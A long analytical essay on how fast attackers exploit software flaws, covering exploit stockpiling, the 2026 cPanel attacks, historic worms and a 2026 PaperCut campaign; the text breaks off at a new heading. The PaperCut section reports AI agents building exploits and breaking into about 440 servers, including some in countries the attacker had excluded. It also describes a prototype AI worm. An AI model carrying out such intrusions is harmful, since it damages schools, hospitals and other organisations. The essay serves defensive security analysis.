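RAND's 2017 study offers the best evidence on how long exploits lasted before AI. The exploits in its collection lasted 6.9 years on average, but about a quarter lasted less than a year and a half and another quarter more than nine and a half. Outsiders found and published only 0.87% of the collection within 90 days and about 5.7% within a year. If the 90-day rate held for flaws under embargo, somebody else would publish about one in 115 of them before a 90-day deadline.

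These figures imply a yearly Persistence of about 0.94 based on rediscovery, or 0.87 based on average life at a constant rate of loss. In the die example, a holder with a Persistence of 0.9 should wait for a 3. Persistence would have to fall to about 0.4 before attacking at any stakes made sense, at which point an unused flaw would be more likely than not to disappear within a year. The die is only an illustration, but it suggests that a modest increase in rediscovery would change little for a patient holder.

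Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND's collection of flaws is also small and may be unrepresentative, and that RAND measured how often flaws became public. Critics of government secrecy, however, worry more about rivals who find the same flaw and also keep it secret. The data end in 2016, before AI agents were finding flaws in real software.

RAND sets out a case for stockpiling flaws, or keeping them for later use, based on the low rate of rediscovery. If software has so many flaws that an attacker can always find another, telling the vendor about one does little to protect users. If flaws are hard to find, a rival probably does not have the same one. The case against is that even a small chance of a rival finding the flaw may be too much if the consequences are severe. RAND also suggests that, because flaws last this long, a few spares may be enough.

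A stockpile of cyber weapons is more expensive to maintain when the flaws they exploit have shorter lives. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues estimate in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* that keeping at least five working weapons would cost the Marine Corps between $125 million and $375 million over five years. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how long each flaw will last. Flaws in the software that runs company networks stayed usable for an average of 1,115 days, longer than flaws in other categories, so weapons built on them need replacing less often. These lifespans are rough. The researchers seldom knew when a flaw first appeared, so they used the date of the last major software release.

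A government that expects the software flaws it holds to last months rather than years could respond without attacking more victims. It could use the flaws sooner, as Axelrod and Iliev predict, or buy fewer.

### Quiet before publication, busy afterwards

To measure how attackers used secret flaws in practice, Bilge and Dumitras took malicious files linked to known flaws and checked when those files had first appeared on 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. They identified 18 zero-days that became public between 2008 and 2011. Attacks using these flaws lasted 312 days on average, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines.

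After publication, the number of different malicious files using these flaws rose by between 183 and 85,000 a day, and by as much as 100,000-fold. Bilge and Dumitras think that repackaging of the same files cannot explain the increase and that other criminals were probably copying exploits that had already worked. They counted files rather than victims, and only on Symantec customers' Windows machines, so the figures do not show how many people were harmed. But they are the clearest evidence here that publication turns quiet use into mass use.

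Secret attacks were not always small. Attackers used three of the 18 flaws to infect thousands or even millions of users, and the Conficker worm reached about 370,000 machines over more than two months without being noticed.

*Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of the 90 zero-days of 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), for the first time attributed more of them to commercial spyware vendors than to traditional state espionage groups. It linked at least ten to Chinese espionage groups, twice as many as in 2024, and nine to financially motivated groups, compared with five in 2024 and ten in 2023. Spyware vendors and spies both depend on staying hidden, so most of the identified attackers had good reason to keep their attacks few and quiet. But Google could attribute only some of the 90, and its review probably misses many of the quietest attacks.

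Some groups out for money did not rush either. An attacker claiming links to the CL0P extortion gang used a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their finances and operations, from 9 August 2025 at the latest, weeks before a fix. Suspicious activity went back to 10 July. The attacker waited until late September to email executives at many organisations, claiming to have stolen their data. The campaign hit many victims but stayed quiet for months, because stealing data does not alert the victim as encrypting it does. Attackers therefore do not always have to choose between staying hidden and attacking many organisations.

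Charrier and colleagues also found that Chinese espionage groups were sharing exploits more widely. These groups once kept zero-days to themselves, but several now use the same flaw close to its publication, and the gap between publication and widespread attack is shrinking. This supports the view that states also hurry to use a flaw that is about to lose its value. The finding is an assessment by Google's analysts, who give no measurement of the gap.

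### Why mass attackers can be slow

Axelrod and Iliev's attacker already has a working exploit, but most criminals must first decide whether a new one is worth building or buying. Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (2021) that mass attackers put this off while their old exploits remain profitable, because a new exploit has a large fixed cost and an existing one is cheap to run.

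In the model by Allodi and colleagues, the number of machines still open to an exploit shrinks exponentially as users install fixes. If 90% of machines have the fix after six months, half are still open after about 54 days, so an old exploit can earn money for a long time. The researchers predict that mass attackers will use one flaw per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit and be slow to take up new ones. They tested this on two million attack signatures recorded by Symantec, comparing each flaw attackers tried on a machine with the next one they tried, and the results supported the predictions. For example, a computer in Switzerland was targeted through a flaw from 2003 and, almost two years later, through one from 2009.

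A shorter window has two opposite effects on such attackers. If users install fixes faster, old exploits stop making money sooner and the attackers need new ones. But a new exploit also has less time to earn back its cost, so fewer may be worth building. Shorter windows alone could therefore reduce mass exploitation.

Cheaper exploits would remove attackers' reason to wait. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that a shortage of skilled people limits cyberattacks today and that attackers have far more vulnerable targets than they can handle. Many firms with weak security have escaped because attacking them was not worth a criminal's time. Weak security is common: the UK government found that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Murphy and Stone expect AI to produce exploits earlier and make each additional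 attack cheaper, so that these firms face more attackers. Their forecast rests on economic reasoning, not a count of AI-assisted attacks. It still gives a better reason to expect mass exploitation than the shorter window does, because even a poor victim is worth attacking when an attack costs almost nothing.

### cPanel: two quiet months and a very busy weekend

cPanel is a control panel that hosting companies use to manage their customers' websites. A flaw that became public in April 2026 let outsiders bypass the login and take full control of a server, including every customer's site on it. Its parent company says that 60 million domains run on cPanel and its companion program WHM, according to a running update by webhosting.today (2026).

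According to webhosting.today (2026), Daniel Pearson, chief executive of the hosting company KnownHost, said his firm had seen attempts to use the flaw as early as 23 February. That was 64 days before any public warning. A timeline in HostingAdvice's *Nearly 9,000 Hosts Are Seeing Ransomware on Their cPanels Right Now* (2026) puts the number of servers involved at about 30. The February date depends on KnownHost's account alone, and webhosting.today reported that cPanel had not publicly addressed it.

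MacDonald (2026), in *Field Notes*, a dated log by someone responding to the attacks, gives independent evidence of a quiet period, though a shorter one. The first attempt in the log came on 11 April. For the next 17 days, a few addresses returned on different days to small groups of unrelated servers, with no more than about 11 attempts a day, and the intruders did nothing further on the servers. MacDonald concluded that somebody with a working exploit was going through a list of targets, since a scanner would have swept the internet.

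Around the middle of April, somebody reported the flaw privately to cPanel. An industry source told webhosting.today that cPanel at first replied that nothing was wrong. The rest happened within three days:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 April, 17:05 | cPanel publishes a notice of the flaw |
| 28 April, 21:36 | cPanel releases the fix |
| 29 April, 02:00 | MacDonald's team has worked out the flaw from the fix |
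| 29 April, 19:46 | The security firm watchTowr publishes a working exploit, and the flaw gets its CVE record |
| 30 April | Attackers begin encrypting and deleting data; CISA adds the flaw to its list |

Attempts in MacDonald's data rose more than tenfold after the exploit came out. The attackers encrypted files for ransom, wiped databases, put spam pages on websites and added servers to botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines.

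The published victim counts are hard to compare because they measure different things. TechNadu's *Hackers Mass-Exploit Critical cPanel Vulnerability May Impact 550,000+ Potentially Vulnerable Servers* (2026) reports figures from Shadowserver, a group that monitors the internet for compromised machines. Censys, a firm that scans the internet, published *The cPanel Situation Is…* (2026).

| Count | What it measures | Origin |
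|---|---|---|
| More than 550,000 | Servers exposed to the flaw, whether or not anyone attacked them | Shadowserver |
| 44,000 on 30 April, later about 2,000 | Servers under attackers' control | Shadowserver |
| 146 on 30 April, 15,448 on 1 May | cPanel servers taking part in malicious activity that day | Censys |
| 8,859 | Servers showing files encrypted by the ransomware | Censys |
| 7,135 | Those among the 8,859 that Censys confirmed were running cPanel | Censys |

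On 30 April, one source counted 44,000 compromised servers and another counted 146 malicious ones. Both may be right, because a compromised server does not necessarily attack others and the two organisations watch different traffic. The most reliable count of ransomware damage on cPanel servers is 7,135, which is a minimum because it includes only servers whose files anyone could see from outside. HostingAdvice's headline figure of nearly 9,000 includes servers that Censys had not confirmed were running cPanel. All these counts understate the number of people affected, since one server can hold hundreds of customers' websites.

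webhosting.today links the fall from 44,000 to hosting companies installing the fix. A fix keeps new intruders out but does not remove those already inside, so some of the fall may come from owners cleaning or shutting down servers, or from intruders who stopped doing anything visible.

The change from quiet to mass use fits what Bilge and Dumitras found, but it does not show that the original attackers rushed into mass attacks. MacDonald found signs of several groups after the exploit came out. One server was completely broken into twice within 51 minutes, with nothing to connect the two break-ins, and some intruders deleted their competitors' malware. Most of the mass attackers were probably newcomers using a free exploit. It is unclear whether the early attackers joined in. At least some attackers were still selective, since Help Net Security's *Multiple threat actors actively exploit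 cPanel vulnerability (CVE-2026-41940)* (2026) reports some targeted attacks alongside the ransomware.

The time-to-exploit was −64 days counting from the fix to KnownHost's first sighting, and one day counting from the CVE record to CISA's listing. Nearly all the damage happened after the exploit became public, which neither figure reflects.

The secrecy of about two weeks between the private report and the fix held back the later mass attackers, but not the attackers who already had the flaw. A longer embargo would have given those quiet attackers more time, and publishing the flaw without a fix in mid-April would probably have started the mass attack before anyone could repair their servers. Defenders had their best chance in the 27 hours or so between cPanel's notice and the public exploit, when several hosting companies blocked outside access to cPanel. In MacDonald's data, servers with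 defences in place by the end of that period were targeted but suffered no further damage.

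## Internet worms, 2001 to 2017: how long attackers took and why worms faded

The attackers who flooded cPanel servers had to aim their tools at each one, whereas a worm spreads by itself because every machine it infects attacks others. Worms are the least selective form of mass exploitation, since their authors usually cannot choose the victims or stop the worm once it is released. Large worms became rare after the time from fix to attack had fallen to days by 2004 and 2005. They should have become more common if a shorter exploitation window pushes attackers toward broad, fast campaigns.

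The table lists nine of the best-known worms. The interval runs from the vendor's release of a fix to the worm's first appearance.

| Worm | Fix released | Worm appeared | Interval | Machines hit | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 18 June 2001 | 12 July 2001 (faster version 19 July) | 24 days (31) | More than 359,000 | Defaced web pages, attacked the White House website |
| Slammer | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 days | At least 75,000 | Overloaded networks with its own traffic |
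| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 days | Estimates from hundreds of thousands to 8 million | Tried to attack a Microsoft update site |
| Witty | 18 March 2004 | 19 March 2004 | 1 day | About 12,000 | Gradually destroyed data on the disk |
| Sasser | 13 April 2004 | 30 April 2004 | 17 days | Hundreds of thousands, by most estimates | Made machines crash and restart |
| Zotob | 9 August 2005 | 14 August 2005 | 5 days | No reliable total | Opened machines to remote control |
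| Conficker | 23 October 2008 | 21 November 2008 | 29 days | Millions | Built a botnet |
| WannaCry | 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 59 days | More than 200,000 | Encrypted files for ransom |
| NotPetya | 14 March 2017 | 27 June 2017 | 105 days | Fewer than 20,000 | Destroyed data behind a ransom demand |

Each of the nine worms used a wormable flaw, one that lets malicious code run on a machine over a network without its user doing anything. Witty used a flaw in firewall products from Internet Security Systems. The other eight used flaws in Microsoft's web server, its database server or services built into Windows.

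The best counts for the early worms come from CAIDA, a San Diego research centre that measures internet traffic. It watches a large block of unused addresses, where almost any incoming traffic is suspect. CAIDA's *Code-Red Worms* gives both dates for Code Red. The first version spread slowly because of a programming mistake, but the version of 19 July infected more than 359,000 machines in 14 hours. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, estimated the cost, including later strains, at more than $2.6 billion.

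The victim counts are less precise than they look. Mikko (2004), in *Witty once more*, a post from the security firm F-Secure, argued that 12,000 was too low for Witty, because many machines broke down before anyone could observe them and others sat behind additional firewalls. The fix dates for Blaster, Sasser, Zotob and Conficker come from Microsoft's security bulletins and are much more certain than the victim counts.

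Conficker's interval depends on which infections are counted as Conficker. Most accounts date the worm to late November, but Bilge and Dumitras date its first infections to before the flaw it used became public, which would make the interval negative. They grouped malicious files by the flaw involved, so the earlier infections may have come from other programs. Microsoft released the fix outside its usual monthly schedule because attackers were already using the flaw against a few targets.

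### Six months for Slammer, one day for Witty

Slammer appeared 185 days after the fix, but its author may have started late, so the interval shows only the longest time the worm could have taken to write after the fix. Its spread shows that many machines were still vulnerable after half a year. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. The worm carried no harmful instructions, but its traffic led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures, and it disabled the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

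Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could. To be useful against a worm this fast, defences must be in place before its release. Moore and colleagues concluded that administrators could not respond to such threats by hand, and that small groups of machines, which had not previously attracted worm authors, were now at risk too. They also advised treating fast worms as standard tools for attackers.

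Witty soon confirmed the warning about small groups. The security firm eEye discovered the flaw on 8 March 2004 and announced it on 18 March, when a fix was available. The worm began spreading the next evening and peaked in about 45 minutes. CAIDA noted that earlier worms had appeared several weeks after the details of a flaw and had often hit people who did not know what software they were running. Witty's victims had all installed security software. CAIDA concluded that the patch model for internet security had "failed spectacularly", since even careful users could not be expected to install a fix overnight.

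Witty is the strongest case here for the 30 extra days in Project Zero's 2021 rule, if the worm's author worked from eEye's description rather than from the fix.

### The stolen exploit and the fix that came first

WannaCry and NotPetya used the same exploit. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, published days after the WannaCry outbreak, traced it to tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Microsoft had released a fix on 14 March 2017 for the flaw, which was in the part of Windows that shares files over a network.

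One month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a large set of exploitation tools. CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017) gives the date as 14 April. Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) examined 12 of the tools. Updates had already protected against nine, including the one that WannaCry later used, and the other three did not work on any version of Windows that Microsoft still supported.

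WannaCry appeared 28 days after the tools became public and 59 days after the fix. The attackers, whom the American and British governments later linked to North Korea, did not have to find a flaw or build an exploit for it. Under the timing model, an exploit that anyone can download is no longer secret, so its new holders had no reason to save it for later.

Microsoft blamed governments for stockpiling flaws and compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. It wanted governments to report flaws to vendors instead of storing, selling or using them. Microsoft had reason to blame others, since the flaw was in its own product. Still, the theft shows a gap in the case for stockpiling that RAND set out, because RAND's low rate of rediscovery doesn't account for flaws being stolen from the stockpile.

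### WannaCry in the hospitals

The fullest official account of the damage is the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), which covers England's National Health Service (NHS). The office, which audits British public spending, puts the number of affected computers worldwide at more than 200,000, in at least 100 countries. In England, WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 trusts out of devices. The other 46 had no reported infection, but many shut down email and other systems as a precaution because no central advice had reached them in time.

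The worm also infected 595 general practices. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at 19,494. At least 139 patients had an urgent referral for possible cancer cancelled, and five hospitals sent emergency patients elsewhere. The auditors found no reported cases of harm to patients, and officials told them that no NHS organisation had paid the ransom.

The WannaCry outbreak could have lasted longer if a security researcher had not activated a "kill-switch" on the evening of 12 May 2017, the day it began. This mechanism in the worm's own code stopped it from locking devices. The infections were mostly in the north, the Midlands and the east of England, and NHS England thinks this is because the worm reached those regions earlier in the day.

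Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which a fix had been available for two months. Early news coverage blamed Windows XP, an old system for which Microsoft had stopped releasing fixes, but only about 5% of NHS computers and equipment still ran it. Computerworld reported that 98.4% of the WannaCry detections recorded by the security firm Kaspersky were on Windows 7. That figure counts attacks that Kaspersky's software blocked on its customers' machines, so it measures attempts rather than damage, but it agrees with the audit.

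On 17 March and again on 28 April, NHS Digital, which ran the service's national computer systems, had told trusts to install the fix. The health department had no formal way of checking whether they did. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it could not force them to improve. Some medical equipment, such as MRI scanners, contained Windows XP, and trusts had to rely on the manufacturers to update it. Infected trusts tended to be large, and some told the auditors that mergers had left them maintaining many versions of Windows. By the evening of Sunday 14 May, when the attack was front-page news, only 44% of general practices had installed the necessary fixes.

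No disclosure deadline would have changed this, because the vendor had fixed the flaw before the public learned of it and the damage happened during the patch gap. A 30-day deadline instead of a 90-day one would bring such a fix out sooner, but that would help only those who install it.

### NotPetya: when the fix was not enough

NotPetya began in Ukraine on 27 June 2017, when the fix was 105 days old and WannaCry had already given every administrator a reason to install it. Microsoft (2017) saw it on more than 12,500 machines there and then in another 64 countries, and found evidence that some infections started from the update program of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting package.

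NotPetya used the same exploit as WannaCry and another from the same leak, both for flaws Microsoft had fixed in March. It could also spread with stolen passwords, so one infected machine could infect fully updated machines on the same network. An organisation that had updated nearly all its computers was in much less danger from WannaCry but could still lose most of them to NotPetya.

Microsoft later counted fewer than 20,000 machines infected with NotPetya, more than 70% of them in Ukraine, according to Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak*. That is about a tenth of WannaCry's total and a twentieth of Code Red's, but machine counts, on which most comparisons of worms rest, are a poor guide to harm. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports a loss of $300 million at the shipping company Maersk alone. The White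 House put the worldwide damage in the billions of dollars and called the attack the "most destructive and costly" in history.

In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks, though the charges remain unproven. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* puts the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. One of them, the Heritage Valley hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost the use of its most important medical systems for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month.

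The attackers behind NotPetya used a free exploit on whatever machines the worm could reach, which does not fit the idea that governments use flaws sparingly on chosen targets. They do seem to have been aiming at Ukraine, where the security firm ESET placed 80% of the damage, but they either could not keep the worm there or did not care to.

### Why large worms became rare

Six of the nine worms in the table appeared in the five years from 2001 to 2005, and only three in the next twelve. The table lists only famous worms, and smaller ones kept appearing. But by 2005 a worm could follow a fix within a week. If speed were what mattered, the following years should have been the worst, so something else must have discouraged worms.

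Worms faded partly because of firewalls, which block unwanted connections from outside. In August 2004 Microsoft released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, which switched the built-in firewall on by default. Home computers that had been exposed to Blaster and Sasser became much harder to reach. A year later Zotob mainly hit Windows 2000, which had no such firewall. The National Audit Office also found that properly managed firewalls facing the internet would have guarded NHS organisations against WannaCry even if they had not installed the fix.

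Firewalls cannot fully explain why worms faded, though. Conficker infected millions of machines four years after Service Pack 2. Computers inside a company network have to accept connections from one another, and a firewall at the edge of the network cannot stop a worm from spreading between them once it has got in.

Automatic updates also helped worms fade by reducing the number of machines they could infect. Microsoft wrote in 2017 that computers with automatic updates switched on were already protected from WannaCry. The longer a worm's author waits after a fix, the fewer vulnerable machines remain. This may give authors a reason to hurry, and Witty, Sasser and Zotob all appeared within weeks of a fix, but faster updating also leaves less to gain from an attack. Large organisations benefit least, because they often delay updates to test them first, and in 2017 they suffered the most visible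 damage.

The third change was in what attackers wanted. Code Red, Slammer and Witty earned their creators nothing. By 2004, criminals could make money by renting out botnets or using them to send spam, and a worm that overloads networks is a bad way to build a botnet because everyone notices it. In its study of Witty, CAIDA called botnets far stealthier than worms and "a more sinister menace". It expected the two to merge, with worms becoming stealthier and more flexible. Conficker did merge them, but it grew so large that companies and researchers formed a coalition, which blocked much of its operators' control over it.

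WannaCry is a good test of the profit explanation because its creators demanded a ransom. They collected only about $140,000 from an attack on more than 200,000 computers, partly because of the kill switch, victims' poor chances of recovering files after paying, and the publicity. Ransomware gangs today generally break into one organisation at a time and negotiate a price, which earns far more per victim.

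Punishment may also have discouraged amateurs. Moore and colleagues wrote in 2003 that worms had so far made it hard to identify and prosecute those responsible. German police later arrested the 18-year-old author of Sasser about a week after it appeared, and police in Morocco and Turkey arrested two men over Zotob within two weeks of its appearance.

The three main explanations overlap in time, and no published study separates their effects. Firewalls fit the sudden drop after 2004 best. Attackers' turn to profit fits the later years better, because Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya show that worms were still technically possible, yet few people chose to release one. Under either explanation, worms faded because of how many machines were open and what attackers could gain from them, not because of how fast attackers worked.

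### Two worms that never came

BlueKeep was one of two later flaws that led many experts to expect a new worm. It was in the remote-access feature of older versions of Windows and could give an outsider full control without a password. Microsoft released fixes on 14 May 2019, even for Windows XP, which it no longer supported, and warned that a worm could use the flaw to spread as WannaCry had. Scans at the time found nearly a million exposed machines. A public exploit appeared in September, and in November attackers used the flaw to install programs that mine cryptocurrency, but no worm followed. The attackers' exploit often crashed the machines it was used on, which gave them away.

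BlueKeep suggests that a flaw can be wormable in principle but too unreliable to use in an actual worm. The warnings may also have helped by prompting more people to install the fix.

Log4Shell, a flaw in the free software component Log4j, became public on 9 December 2021. A vast number of programs use Log4j to record events, and the flaw let outsiders run commands on the machine. Mass attacks began within hours, and the internet company Cloudflare later found attempts dating from 1 December. Attackers installed cryptocurrency-mining programs and added machines to botnets. In July 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, concluded that attackers had used the flaw less than many experts had predicted, and that the flaw would remain in some systems for a decade or longer.

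Here the window was about as short as it could be, and attackers responded with broad, fast campaigns, but they didn't need a worm. An attacker can now scan the whole internet for one kind of flaw in under an hour from a few machines, and so can reach most exposed victims without giving up control to a self-copying program. The cPanel attacks followed the same pattern. The decline of worms is therefore weak evidence against the argument that short windows favour mass exploitation. It is better evidence that attackers prefer methods they can control, and that machines behind firewalls became harder to attack in large numbers than servers that have to face the internet.

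Internet-connected devices such as cameras and routers are a partial exception. In 2016 Mirai, a self-spreading program, controlled about 600,000 of them at its peak, having broken into most through factory-set passwords. Its operators used them to flood websites with traffic. These devices often have no firewall in front of them and rarely receive updates, and their owners seldom notice an infection.

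### What AI could change

Every worm in the table relied on a small, fixed set of methods, so defenders who learned those methods could stop it. In June 2026 a University of Toronto team led by Nicolas Papernot described a prototype worm without this limit. It uses an AI model to choose an attack for each machine it attacks, according to InternetUA's *Нова тактика кібератак* (2026), which draws on a New York Times report. The prototype spread through an isolated test network without human help. The team adapted an openly available model and withheld the model's name and some technical details so that criminals could not copy the work.

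Papernot concluded that only a perfectly secure system could withstand such a worm, and that none is feasible at present. The worm would undo much of what automatic updates achieved, because it could look for other weaknesses on each machine and any single fix would matter less. One fix stopped WannaCry on the machines that had it, but NotPetya, with only a few methods, could already get around that fix on some networks.

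*You can't patch your way out of it* (Page, 2026) describes the prototype AI worm as cheap but adds that not all experts see a reason to panic. The researchers who built it say it could help the world prepare (Mogensen, 2026, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads*). In October, Anthropic warned that AI-powered worms could soon spread across smart gadgets (eNCA, 2026, *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*). Mirai gives that warning some historical support.

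The prototype does not remove the other obstacles. It needs some fairly powerful computers on the network to run its model, although it can attack weaker devices such as laptops, printers and cameras. A test network also has no staff to notice the intrusion and disconnect machines, whereas the NHS contained much of WannaCry's damage by switching systems off. Even a more capable worm would still attract attention and be hard to control, which is a problem for criminals. Those drawbacks matter much less to attackers who want destruction, as the American government says the military officers behind NotPetya did.

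## PaperCut, 2026: hundreds of AI agents against one product

At the start of September 2026, an attacker used AI agents to break into at least 440 servers running PaperCut, a program that schools and companies use to track and charge for printing. These servers belonged to real organisations, whereas the Toronto team's AI worm ran only on an isolated test network. The campaign is unusually well documented because the attacker left many working files on a server that anyone could read.

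GreyNoise, which monitors the internet for scans and attacks, published its account on 9 September, the same day as Blackpoint's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*. Blackpoint, which protects customers' networks, had stopped an attack on one customer and traced it to the attacker's server. *Inside a PaperCut Attacker’s AI Toolkit* (2026) followed in October. All three studies examined that server, so they may share errors in the attacker's records. For example, Blackpoint found that one of the attacker's tools had for a while recorded successes before any connection had opened.

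### From the first fix to the mass attack

PaperCut published its advisory on 27 August, after attackers had broken into some of its customers' systems. The attacks used two zero-days that together let an outsider run commands on a PaperCut server without logging in. A university customer's security team supplied the information that let the company reproduce the problem, according to Help Net Security's *PaperCut NG/MF vulnerabilities exploited in zero-day attacks* (2026). PaperCut learned of the flaws from the attacks, so there was no embargo.

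PaperCut's *URGENT Security Advisory* (2026) lists three emergency fixes in five days. The third repaired two faults, one of which had broken some customers' logins, and blocked more routes that attackers were already using to get in. The emergency versions kept the unfixed program's version number, so the security warning stayed on screen after customers installed them. The company did not release fully tested versions until 10 September.

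The attacker behind the AI campaign was probably not involved in the first attacks, since the files show that they started from the public advisory. The table combines GreyNoise's timeline with PaperCut's.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August, 16:10 | PaperCut releases its first emergency fix |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker sets up an empty workspace and downloads the advisory and copies of PaperCut from before and after the fix |
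| 31 August, 16:09 | The attacker's first scanning tool picks out 462 possibly vulnerable servers |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in, at an organisation in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | The attacker controls that organisation's whole network |
| 1 September, 08:22 | PaperCut releases its third emergency fix |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The mass attack starts: 11 organisations in 26 seconds, 78 in the first hour |
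| 1 September, 23:12 | Last break-in of the day; more than 223 servers so far |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last break-in of the day; at least 440 servers in total |

The attacker started with an empty workspace and first broke in just under four hours later. In that time the attacker compared the two versions of the program, produced an exploit, listed targets and built a small test network to practise on. Skilled people can do some of this as quickly. MacDonald's team, for example, took about four and a half hours to work out the cPanel flaw from its fix. The PaperCut attacker also searched for other people's published exploits, and later used one from a public attack toolkit when the campaign's own method proved unreliable.

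The attacker moved more slowly outside those four hours. Work began four days after the first fix, and more than 11 hours passed between the takeover of the Australian network and the mass attack. The mass attack came a little under five days after the first fix, about the same interval as for the Zotob worm in 2005. AI made the work much quicker once it began, but customers still had time in those first days to protect themselves by installing a fix or blocking outside access. The first two fixes may not have been enough on their own, given what the third one closed.

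### Which models the agents used

According to GreyNoise, the attacker used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and none of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's Codex served only as the harness, the software that gives a model access to files and commands and keeps it working through a task. The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026) describes agents "powered by OpenAI Codex, a DeepSeek model" and public attack tools, which could be misread to mean that OpenAI's models were involved. Blackpoint could not identify the model behind every change to the code.

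OpenAI can close the account of a customer who misuses its models, but it has little control over someone who connects its harness to another company's model. DeepSeek lets anyone download many of its models, and people who run their own copies don't need an account that the company could close. GreyNoise concludes that safeguards on American models have not kept attackers from using AI in break-ins around the world.

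### What the agents did and what the person did

The attacker's files include notes in which an AI assistant recorded finished tasks, obstacles and next steps so that a later session could continue the work. In them, the assistant mentioned "the material dump requested by user" and a long scan that the user had interrupted. After the interruption, it planned a quicker first check to rule out servers that weren't running PaperCut.

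The agents studied the fix, wrote and tested tools, sorted failed attacks by cause and changed the code accordingly. On the afternoon of 1 September, they found and repaired a bug while the campaign was running. The person gave them tasks, interrupted them at times and, early on, answered a request for permission to continue. The person presumably also chose PaperCut as the target, though none of the accounts documents that decision.

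Ordinary scripts carried out much of the attack. Blackpoint found one that could process 200 targets at once and retry failures for up to 100 rounds. Blackpoint classed this script, and the tools that filtered targets by country, as conventional automation. The figure of "hundreds" of AI agents comes from GreyNoise. Blackpoint doesn't say how many agents there were, and a script can attack 200 servers in parallel without 200 agents.

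The two firms also differ in how they describe the agents' independence. GreyNoise told SC Media, in *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, that "the overwhelming majority of the tasks were autonomous", with a handful of apparent human interruptions. Blackpoint writes that the campaign "is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". Both can be right, because a person who makes only a few decisions can still choose what the agents attack.

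The agents did not always follow even those decisions. The attacker had a list of 28 countries to avoid, 11 of them former Soviet republics, and GreyNoise believes the attacker probably speaks Russian. The agents still broke into 20 servers in eight of the listed countries, including nine in South Africa and five in Brazil. GreyNoise could not determine why. Blackpoint found a later instruction to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe off new target lists. Those four countries account for 16 of the 20 servers, so the attacker may have noticed the mistake.

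### Who the victims were and what the attacker gained

The 440 servers belonged to at least 395 organisations in 48 countries. The United States had the most (98), followed by the United Kingdom (59), and France and Spain (31 each). Schools, universities and other education bodies ran 204 of the servers. GreyNoise thinks this probably reflects who buys PaperCut rather than any interest in schools. A 2023 estimate by CISA and the FBI supports that view, putting education organisations' share of the PaperCut servers exposed to the internet in the United States at about 68%.

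The attacker had therefore chosen a product and targeted whichever customers were exposed. GreyNoise had been tracking the same address since early July, when it was probing equipment and software from five other vendors, which suggests the attacker was looking for any popular product with a usable flaw. Although a PaperCut server only manages printing, it is valuable to an attacker because it usually runs with high privileges and connects to the directory that holds an organisation's user accounts.

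Getting in was much easier than getting further, as GreyNoise's counts show.

| What the attacker achieved | Servers | Share of the 440 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the server | 440 | 100% |
| Collected login details | 280 | 64% |
| Obtained deeper secrets from the operating system or the network | 147 | 33% |
| Gained full control of the organisation's network | 12 | 3% |

At one American high school, the attacker went from the first break-in to full control of the network in seven minutes. The fastest case took five minutes and the slowest 144. In each of the 12 networks, the attacker copied the database holding the organisation's passwords in protected form. In a log PaperCut published from the earlier zero-day attacks, the intruder took about 27 minutes just to look around and download two remote-access programs.

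Differences between the victims' networks stopped many of the attacks. Blackpoint recovered a file that sorted 291 failures by cause. In 60 of them, the attacker could run commands on the server but could not create an administrator account, because Windows denied permission, the server could not reach the central directory or, in seven cases, the machine did not run Windows. Security software blocked some of the attacker's tools, and a Cloudflare firewall protected at least one target. Organisations had these ordinary defences in place before anyone knew of the flaws.

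The attacker also neglected many victims. GreyNoise found delays of several days between a break-in and the next step, which it attributes to the attacker's inaction. AI eased the shortage of skilled labour that Murphy and Stone describe, but only up to the point of entry. Someone still had to decide what to do with 440 servers, while GreyNoise and its partners were already warning the servers' owners. The October study found that the attacker still had working connections into 45 victims when its researchers captured the files. The researchers passed the victims' details to national response teams.

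The attacker's goal is unknown. Nevan Beal of Blackpoint told The Hacker News that the methods fit someone collecting access to networks, which criminals often sell to ransomware gangs, but that the evidence did not confirm this. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker would steal data, deploy ransomware or hand the access to others.

### A familiar attack, with fewer people

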